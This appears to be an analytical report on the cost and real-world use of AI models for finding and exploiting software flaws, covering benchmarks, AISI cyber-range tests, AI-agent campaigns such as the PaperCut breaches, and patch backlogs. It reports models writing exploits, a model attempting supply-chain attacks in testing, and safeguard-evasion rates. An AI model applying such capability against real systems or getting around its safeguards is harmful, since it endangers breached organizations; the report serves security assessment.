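In the Firefox tests, the researchers also identified for the model which code changes fixed security flaws. An attacker watching Mozilla's public code would first have to find those fixes among many other changes. This is easier with Windows because Microsoft publishes a short notice about each flaw on the day it releases the patch. The model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before Microsoft's automatic update service delivered the patches to any computer the service manages.

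The test setup may have limited the models' performance. The researchers kept the software around the model simple and capped its budget. A criminal group with a valuable target could pay for more than three attempts.

### The price of a whole search

No published patch points to a zero-day flaw, so the attacker also has to pay to search for it. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published some of the first prices for such a search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The search produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the computer over the network.

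The run that found this flaw cost less than $50. Anthropic's researchers warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the 1,000 runs would find the flaw.

A better measure is cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs k and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is k/p. Irregular proposed this measure, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, explains it in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

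The 1,000 OpenBSD runs cost up to $20 each on average, and the worst flaw turned up only once. If only that flaw counts as a success, the chance of success per run is about one in 1,000 and the expected cost is $20,000. If 40 findings count, the expected cost per success is $500. The one in 1,000 estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single find. If it is right, another 1,000 runs would miss the flaw about 37 percent of the time, and someone would need about 3,000 runs, or $60,000, to be 95 percent sure of finding it.

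A software maker benefits from every flaw the search finds because it can fix them all, while an attacker benefits only from flaws that are useful in an attack. The worst OpenBSD flaw could let an attacker crash a computer but not take it over. Anthropic also searched FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, but Carlini and colleagues thought the one they described in detail would be hard to exploit.

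The Linux kernel resisted remote attacks better. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in it, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of those because the kernel has several layers of protection. It succeeded only in privilege escalation, in which an attacker who already has access to the computer gains more permissions.

One of Anthropic's Linux exploits, built from a flaw that was already public, cost under $1,000 and took half a day. But the researchers chose this example from more than 20 successes, which the model produced by attacking 40 flaws it had picked from a list of 100 known ones. The exploit also needed a setting that most well-protected computers disable. The average of about $2,000 in the later Windows study is a better guide to what an exploit costs, because it divides the cost of all the work by the number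 of successes.

AISI found a similar gap when it tested models on a cloud computing system. One model discovered a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI reported that the whole project cost up to £1,000.

Researchers outside the AI companies have published much lower costs. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Sean Heelan's agents wrote more than 40 exploits for a single flaw at a cost of $50. Two other researchers, Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft, spent $600 over 30 days and found more than 100 exploitable flaws in drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, or less than $6 a flaw. But $600 is less than one day's pay for an expert at the rate Ablon and Bogart assumed, so it presumably leaves out the time of the people who set up the agents and checked the results.

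Spending too little on each attempt can also raise the cost per success, because nearly all very short attempts fail. The cost per success falls as attempts get longer, then rises again as more of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. When AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8 percent of the tasks were solvable only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also found that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled, so the last few percentage points on a hard task can cost far more than the first.

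### Exploit benchmarks

Prices from individual projects depend heavily on which targets the researchers chose, while benchmarks give every model the same targets. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported Anthropic's results on three benchmarks.

ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed version and the patch, and a program checks its progress through 16 stages. At the last stage, the model can run any code inside the engine. In May, Mythos Preview reached that stage with 21 of the flaws. The only other model on the scoreboard to reach it did so with two, and needed its developer's own specialized software. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against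 Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the benchmark by September.

ExploitGym is much larger, with 898 patched flaws in open-source programs, Chrome's engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model gets a description, a proof of concept and two hours. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or about 17 percent, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The main test switched off some of the protections that real systems use, so fewer of these exploits would work in practice, though an attacker could spend more than two hours on each flaw.

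The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures how much simulated money a model can steal from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next model. Smart contracts are unusually well suited to this kind of attack because the attacker gets the money directly from the exploit. With only 12 contracts, the total is also sensitive to a few valuable ones.

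In Anthropic's best-known result, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview wrote working Firefox exploits 181 times, in a test where Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. That count is easy to misread because most of the exploits were repeats. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a scathing critique, quotes Anthropic's own statement that almost every success used the same two flaws. Without those two, the model's success rate fell from 72.4 percent to 4.4 percent.

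flyingpenguin concluded that on the remaining flaws, Mythos Preview was no better than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.6. The June study contradicts this, since Mythos Preview exploited eight separate Firefox flaws and Sonnet 4.6 only one.

Older models can also exploit many known flaws if people build good software around them. Resilient Cyber describes MOAK, a system of five cooperating agents that exploited 174 of 178 flaws. It ran on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which anyone could pay to use. Attackers had already exploited all 178 flaws, so they were probably easier to exploit than average.

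Undiscovered flaws in real products remain much harder to find and exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on actual software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved more challenges than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in widely used software. Its successful runs were also much cheaper at the same price per token. Yet most of the medium and hard challenges stayed unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level. The model that had a perfect score on known flaws in a single browser engine still failed at much of this work.

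### Attacks on simulated networks

Once inside a company, an attacker has to move between computers, collect passwords and reach something valuable. AISI tests this with simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones," has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, which would cost around $2,000 at Ablon and Bogart's rate.

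In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower," in three of ten attempts. A model's abilities can therefore improve a good deal between public announcements.

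An attempt at these networks with the full allowance of 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But for that price, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. The networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

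AISI then spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and the designers deliberately left no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder had reported that it could nearly complete The Last Ones.

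*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs are a small sample, but 12 successes make a true success rate below about 78 percent unlikely.

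Three features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result is still strong evidence that good security settings won't stop the best models if nobody is watching the network.

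At these prices, the criminal group in the earlier example would pay $2,000 for the exploit and $168 for the work on each of its 400 targets. If half of its attacks succeed, it breaks even on victims worth about $350 each, compared with $1,110 before AI. This assumes that the group needs no human help to collect the money and that half the attacks still work when defenders are watching. If only one attack in ten works, the break-even value rises to about $1,730, which is more than before AI.

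| Task | Model | Published (2026) | Cost | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of concept from Firefox patches | Mythos Preview | June | Not given | First in 12 minutes, all in about 3 hours | 14 of 18 flaws |
| Exploits from Firefox patches | Mythos Preview | June | Not given | First in under 1 hour, all in about 12 hours | 8 of 18 flaws |
| Proofs of concept from Windows patches | Mythos Preview | June | About $2,200 | First in 31 minutes, all within 6 hours | 18 of 21 flaws |
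| Privilege escalation from Windows patches | Mythos Preview | June | $15,700 | Hours | 8 of 21 flaws |
| Search of OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | April | Under $20,000 | Not given | Several dozen findings in about 1,000 runs |
| Search of FFmpeg | Mythos Preview | April | About $10,000 | Not given | Several important flaws in several hundred runs |
| One Linux exploit from a known flaw | Mythos Preview | April | Under $1,000 | Half a day | One chosen from more than 20 successes |
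| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | July | About $85 per attempt | Not given | Never finished |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Not given | Not given | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | Median $429 | Median 42.6 hours | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Median $168 | Median 15.4 hours | 12 of 12 runs |

### How quickly prices fall

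These prices will probably look high within a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $2,000 exploit would cost about $150 a year later. The cost falls by about 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches a score, and by about 32 percent a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, the same exploit would cost less than $30 after a year.

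Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, based this estimate on five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which measures hacking. But the Zero Energy results fit the pattern. The median cost of a success fell 61 percent between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart. That is only one comparison, and the newer model was more capable as well as cheaper to run.

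Further price cuts may also matter less to attackers than the first ones did. If the cost of the work on each target falls from $168 to $13, a criminal group saves $155 per target, much less than a day of a skilled person's time costs.

### How long restricted access lasts

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and other makers of important software, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within six to twelve months.

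OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, after about five months. OpenAI relied more on safeguards than on restricting who could use the model. It reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of test requests meant to get around those safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent matters because an attacker can keep trying, although OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky and limits what they can do.

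Anyone can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it didn't get as far as the other models.

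AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that at least one open-weight model has repeated the large jump that Mythos Preview made in the spring. AISI had cautioned in July that open-weight models might not do so. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. On three new ranges, the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither completed AISI's hardest range.

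If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the restricted release gave its users a lead of about seven months over people with open-weight models, and a shorter lead over those who could get past OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came out in September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match it between January and April 2027.

A seven-month lead helps a company that can search its own code and send out fixes automatically. It helps hospitals much less, because they take well over a year on average to install a patch, according to the estimate Song cited.

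## What attackers have done with AI so far

Attackers exploited more newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. AI's contribution to that increase is hard to estimate because few attacks leave good evidence that the attacker used it.

### Google's count of exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers for Google, found 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). The count comes from GTIG's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on September 30, 2026.

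| GTIG's count | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already known, per month | About 3 | About 7 |
| Exploited flaws GTIG rated high risk | 28 | 75 |

The figures for known flaws are GTIG's totals minus the zero-days, assuming the totals include every zero-day. On that assumption, attackers used about four more known flaws and three more zero-days each month than in 2025. Zero-days still made up roughly 60 percent of the total, down from about three quarters.

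GTIG attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning serious known flaws into working attacks. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, quotes GTIG researchers as saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI study patches, announcements and proofs of concept than to look for new flaws. The tests by Xiao and colleagues show that models can do this work, but they don't show that attackers' use of models caused the increase.

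Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because the number published each month doubled between January and August. They exploited 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in those months. If roughly 48,000 flaws came out in 2025, as Chauvin estimated, the 127 that GTIG counted are about 0.26 percent of them. Attackers who kept exploiting the same small share of a growing list would have produced much the same totals with or without AI.

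Other counts show less change. Garrity found no such rise in the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication. VulnCheck's much longer list includes many flaws in WordPress plugins, which could hide an increase in the most serious attacks. High-risk figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) fit that explanation, since they rose from about two a month to nine, although GTIG assigns the ratings itself. GTIG also warned in its review of zero-days in 2025 that its figures may miss some attacks and can change as past incidents come to light.

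### A flaw that a defender's AI found

In February 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. An AI research agent called Hacktron had found the flaw, which let outsiders run commands on a server without logging in. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its public disclosure and five more within seven days. They stole data and installed malicious programs, including some that mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

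Nothing in GTIG's account suggests that the attackers used AI, and the Log4j case showed that four days is not unusually fast. The BeyondTrust case is better evidence of what can happen when AI helps defenders find more flaws. Mosk found that software makers' extra disclosures hadn't led to more exploitation overall, but BeyondTrust's customers had only a few days to act on this disclosure.

AI also tends to find flaws that would be useful to attackers. Half of the flaws that GTIG thought AI had probably discovered could let an attacker run their own code on a computer remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. GTIG rated 58 percent of these flaws as medium risk, about twice the share for other flaws, but it rated only about 3 percent of either group higher. GTIG thinks the difference is largely because people tend to point their AI tools at important infrastructure.

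### A zero-day built with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported in May that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day. SiliconANGLE (2026) called it the first confirmed case. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser, and it let attackers get around two-factor authentication, the second check many services make after a user enters a password.

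GTIG had high confidence that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It cited the code's textbook formatting and made-up severity score. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. GTIG may have had other evidence.

The Next Web describes the flaw as a logic error that traditional scanning tools didn't recognize as an error. Fuzzing is poor at finding such errors because they don't make a program crash. If AI did find this one, attackers can now use it to find a kind of flaw that used to require careful reading by an expert.

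The criminals planned to attack many organizations at once, but GTIG thinks errors in how they used the exploit probably interfered with the plan. GTIG also alerted the software's maker, which issued a patch. The Next Web states that this prevented the attack, but a Fortune report in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says only that it may have. The group already had a record of mass exploitation, so the case shows AI helping experienced criminals rather than beginners.

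### The PaperCut campaign

By the end of August, an attacker had used AI agents to break into hundreds of organizations through flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools, companies and governments use to manage printing. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes the findings of GreyNoise, a security company that runs a network of sensors to attract and record attacks.

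The attacker, who probably speaks Russian, started with an empty workspace and set up a private copy of the vulnerable software to practice on. Less than four hours later, the attacker was running code on a victim's server. Within another two hours, they had domain administrator rights, which give control of the Windows computers and accounts across an organization's network.

The attacker then handed most of the work to hundreds of AI agents. The agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries, including 11 organizations in 26 seconds. But they got full control of the network at very few of these organizations.

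| What the attacker achieved | Victims | Share of the 395 organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into a PaperCut server | 395 | 100% |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 | 71% |
| Took secrets belonging to the operating system or network | 147 | 37% |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

Where the agents got full control, they took between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school. Where they didn't, they may have met defenses they couldn't get past, or the attacker may not have wanted to go further. In the first attacks on these flaws, PaperCut noticed that security software sometimes stopped the intruder and isolated the server. If that also happened in this campaign, it supports Lohn's point that defenders can still stop an attacker who is already inside.

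#### Whether the flaws were zero-days

Attackers first used the two PaperCut flaws as zero-days, but patches had been available for three days when this campaign began. PaperCut warned customers on August 27 that attackers were already breaking in, and released emergency patches the next day (Zorz 2026, *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers*). GreyNoise reports in *Agents Gone Wild* that the attacker developed, tested and used the exploits on August 31. By then the security company Rapid7 had published a technical overview of the flaws, so the attacker had both the overview and the patches to work from.

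Three days was very little time for customers. The first patch also didn't fully fix the flaws, and PaperCut replaced it on August 28, according to *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026). Researchers at watchTowr, another security company, found several ways around the early patches. PaperCut issued three emergency releases in all, then replaced them with a fully tested version on September 10, according to The Hacker News' *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws* (2026). A cautious administrator who waited for the tested version would have been exposed for the first ten days of the campaign.

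On August 27, PaperCut told customers to block access to their PaperCut servers from the public internet. This protected anyone who did it from this kind of attack before a patch existed.

#### What the campaign says about cost

The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but with a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used hacking tools that anyone can download. Nothing in GreyNoise's findings suggests that the attacker had access to a model as strong as Mythos Preview, so restricting the best models wouldn't have prevented the campaign.

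The attacker left parts of a server open to the internet, where the security company Hunt.io found working files. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* (2026) reports that these files listed 1,005 potential targets and recorded 2,165 exploitation attempts. If the list covers the same servers that GreyNoise counted, the attacker broke into about 44 percent of them, close to the one-in-two success rate in the earlier illustrative case of a criminal group.

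An attacker who earns money only from full control of a network would do much worse, because only 12 of about 1,000 attempts achieved it, or one in 84. GreyNoise didn't report what the agents cost, but prices from AISI's tests allow rough estimates. At $1.19 per target, the price of one DeepSeek model's attempt at a simulated network, the attacker would spend about $100 for each network fully controlled. At $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, the attacker would spend about $14,000, although a stronger model would presumably succeed more often. An attack with a low success rate can still be profitable if each attempt is cheap enough.

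The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia and China. Such mistakes can be dangerous for criminals, who often avoid victims in their own country so that the local police have less reason to pursue them.

Nobody has established what the attacker wanted, so the number of victims doesn't reliably indicate the harm. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) quotes an analyst at Blackpoint Cyber, which investigated the campaign independently. The analyst said the methods were typical of someone collecting access to networks, but couldn't confirm that the attacker was selling that access. More than half of the victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than to deliberate targeting.

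PaperCut was also a popular target before AI agents. In 2023, at least two ransomware gangs and an Iranian state-backed group exploited an earlier flaw in the program. In 2026, by contrast, one attacker could build an exploit in an afternoon and use it on hundreds of organizations without a large team.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP2Shell flaws looked far more dangerous because PHP runs around 70 percent of websites. An attacker who could exploit them reliably would have had millions of targets instead of thousands.

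Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found several of the underlying bugs in 2024, but these went unfixed because nobody could exploit them, worrying as they were. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that the small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years. Like Microsoft's ratings in the Windows tests, the decision to leave the bugs unfixed depended on how hard they were to exploit at the time, and AI has since made them easier to exploit.

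Word of the flaws leaked before the patches came out on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17 and says that mass activity began soon after the patches appeared. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's decoy servers received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch and recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses over roughly 48 hours. The decoys only imitate PHP, so OffSeq could not tell whether the attempts would have worked.

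By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Most of the widespread activity Arghire described therefore seems to have been attempts that failed or that nobody could confirm.

#### One attack that succeeded

At least one attacker broke into real systems. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker took full control of 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The Israeli security company Dream observed the attack on October 25, four days after the patches, and suspects the attacker has links to China.

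The attacker's own files show how few of the possible targets were breached. A search found about 19,000 firewalls of one make with management pages open to the internet. The software version was visible on about 5,000. The attacker kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a suitable version, which left 240, and broke into about one in ten of them.

This narrowing was partly deliberate, since spies target particular countries. But Dream also found that the attacker had tailored the exploit to this firewall's software. An exploit that depends on how a program lays out its memory often has to be adapted to each version and setup, whereas the PaperCut exploit could work in much the same way against hundreds of servers. This probably helps explain why flaws in a niche printing program led to more known victims than flaws in software that runs most of the web.

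PHP runs on websites, but like Log4j, it is also built into other products, including the firewalls. A firewall's owner usually has to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update.

Dream found signs of AI use in this attack too. The attacker had installed Claude Code and an AI hacking platform set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that a model had helped write them. A state-backed group might well have managed the attack without AI, so these signs don't show how much AI helped.

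#### Emergency or overreaction

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria." Organizations around the world had rushed to respond, and some, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, had temporarily limited access to their sites.

There may be few known victims because the warnings led organizations to patch quickly or block access in time. The exploit may instead have been too difficult to use widely, in which case most organizations would have been safe for a few more weeks anyway. Comparing similar servers patched on different days would help distinguish between these explanations. Arghire noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so there should be many that were patched late.

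The first patches didn't end the danger. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw could, in some circumstances, give attackers a similar way in.

### How investigators recognize AI

The PaperCut campaign was evidently not the only one of its kind. In November, GTIG described an AI system that wrote exploits for patched flaws and launched them in real attacks without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). GTIG also saw government-backed hackers and criminals adopting groups of cooperating agents (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

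| Case in 2026 | What AI did | When attacks began | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondTrust, February | A defender's agent found the flaw | Within four days of disclosure | Six groups of attackers used the flaw within a week |
| Web administration tool, May | Helped criminals write an exploit, and probably find the flaw | The criminals built the exploit before any patch | Their own errors probably hindered the attack |
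| PaperCut, August | Helped write the exploits and ran most of the attack | Three days after the first patch, though others had attacked earlier | 395 organizations breached |
| PHP2Shell, October | Helped researchers build exploits, and apparently helped one attacker | First attempts four days before the patch | 25 servers taken over in one attack |

Investigators often learned that attackers had used AI because the attackers were careless. The criminals in May left an invented severity score in their code, and the PaperCut attacker left files on an open server. A more careful attacker could use the same models without leaving such traces, so the known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample, and AI-assisted attackers may be less clumsy than these cases suggest.

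Investigators can also overestimate AI's role. Programmers of all kinds now use AI to write code, so signs of it in an attacker's scripts may not mean that the attack depended on it. To show that AI made an attack possible, investigators would need evidence that the attacker couldn't have carried it out otherwise. The PaperCut campaign comes closest to providing that evidence, because a person working alone could hardly break into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. But a conventional automated program, once written, might have been able to break in that quickly.

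### The fall in time to exploit

People who believe that AI has sped up attacks often cite figures from Mandiant, which Google owns. In its analyses, the average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22, five days in 2023 and minus seven days in 2025.

AI agents can't have had much to do with most of the drop, because 58 of the 70 days came by 2023, when models could not carry out this kind of work on their own. Even the 2025 figure predates Mythos Preview and the first zero-day exploit that GTIG attributed to AI. Attackers were already getting faster for other reasons, and the series can't show how much AI has sped them up since.

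The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when defenders have time to patch most flaws. If attackers exploit three flaws 60 days before the patch and seven flaws 16 days after it, the average is about minus seven days, although defenders had more than two weeks to install the patch for most of the flaws. The average can fall because attackers use more zero-days, use them earlier, or exploit patched flaws sooner, and only the last of these gives defenders less time to install a patch.

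The series also leaves out the many flaws that attackers are not known to have exploited, because no time to exploit can be calculated for them. As a result, attackers can appear to be slowing down when they are doing more harm. If AI let the attackers in the example exploit ten more flaws, each 30 days after its patch, the number of exploited flaws would double, but the average would rise from minus seven days to about plus 12.

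Attackers seem to exploit flaws faster in recent years partly because slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. A flaw from December 2025 that attackers first use in 2027 can't affect a figure published in 2026. Such late cases have had years to show up in the figures for 2018–19. Investigators may also discover that an attack began earlier than they thought, which lowers the average.

PHP2Shell's measured time to exploit depends heavily on whose observations are used. It was minus four days based on the attempts Arghire reported, meaning they began four days before the patch. Based on OffSeq's decoys alone, exploitation began less than one day before the patch. The attack that Dream observed came four days after the patch.

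Time to exploit also ignores everything after the first attack. It was negative for PaperCut because someone used the flaws before the patch was released, but the 395 organizations in the AI-run campaign lost control of their servers afterward. Whether they were breached depended on how long a second attacker took to build an exploit and how long they took to install the patch or cut off access. A security team would learn more from the median number of days between patch and breach across all eventual victims, but this is harder to measure because many victims never find out when an attacker got in.

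### Losses, ransoms and insurance claims

If AI has made attacks cheaper, the effect should eventually appear in victims' losses. None of the four cases includes a total for losses, and the broader statistics can't be used to isolate AI's share.

Annual cybercrime totals changed a great deal before capable agents existed. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in internet crime losses in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Ransomware payments fell by about a third that year, to roughly $814 million, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Well over a third of the FBI's total came from investment fraud, which doesn't require a software flaw, while Chainalysis counts only payments it can trace to ransomware groups. An increase in either total after 2025 would therefore not by itself be evidence that cheaper exploits were responsible.

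Total ransom payments can also fall while attacks increase. The total is the number of victims times the share who pay times the average payment. If the number of victims doubles but the share who pay drops from 60 to 20 percent, and the average payment stays the same, the total falls by a third, even though twice as many organizations have had to rebuild their systems. The fall in payments that GRC described could therefore have occurred even as attacks increased.

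Insurance claims include some of the costs that ransom figures leave out, such as repairs and lost business. But only insured organizations file claims, and insurers often require basic protections before selling a policy. Claims data may therefore largely miss the small, poorly defended organizations that Murphy and Stone expect AI to put most at risk. Claims also take time to settle, and a company that files one often can't tell whether the intruder used AI.

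A more useful comparison would separate victims by size and by how the attacker got in. If cheap agents are changing who is worth attacking, breaches through known flaws should rise faster among small organizations than among large ones, and faster than breaches through stolen passwords. The increase should also be larger after capable open-weight models appear. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, so 2027 is the first year in which claims could fully reflect a model of that strength.

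## Whether software makers can fix flaws as fast as models find them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the best public figures on what happens to flaws after a model finds them. The software makers in the program found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own products in the first month, but they publish little about the repairs. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes how many of the flaws it found there have reached each stage between discovery and patch.

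### From candidate to patch

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic's scans had found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. At those rates, Anthropic expected the scans to have found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity.

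Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, so much of the delay came before maintainers knew about the flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count missed some patches. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest repairs, which weren't finished yet.

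More than five months later, the first reason explains much less. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November 2.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
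| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of patched flaws by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the reports were only weeks old in November. Still, the backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled.

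Most of the candidate flaws haven't reached a maintainer. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those reviewed had been sent to maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without outside review. It calls human review "the rate limiting step."

### Two counts of the same repairs

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding, and they show different numbers of fixes. In September, when there were 26,153 candidates, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard total was 421. By November 2, the ledger count was 217 and the dashboard total was 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the ledger and concluded that maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws in two months, while Anthropic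 added nearly 12,000 candidates. The dashboard total rose by 208 over the same period.

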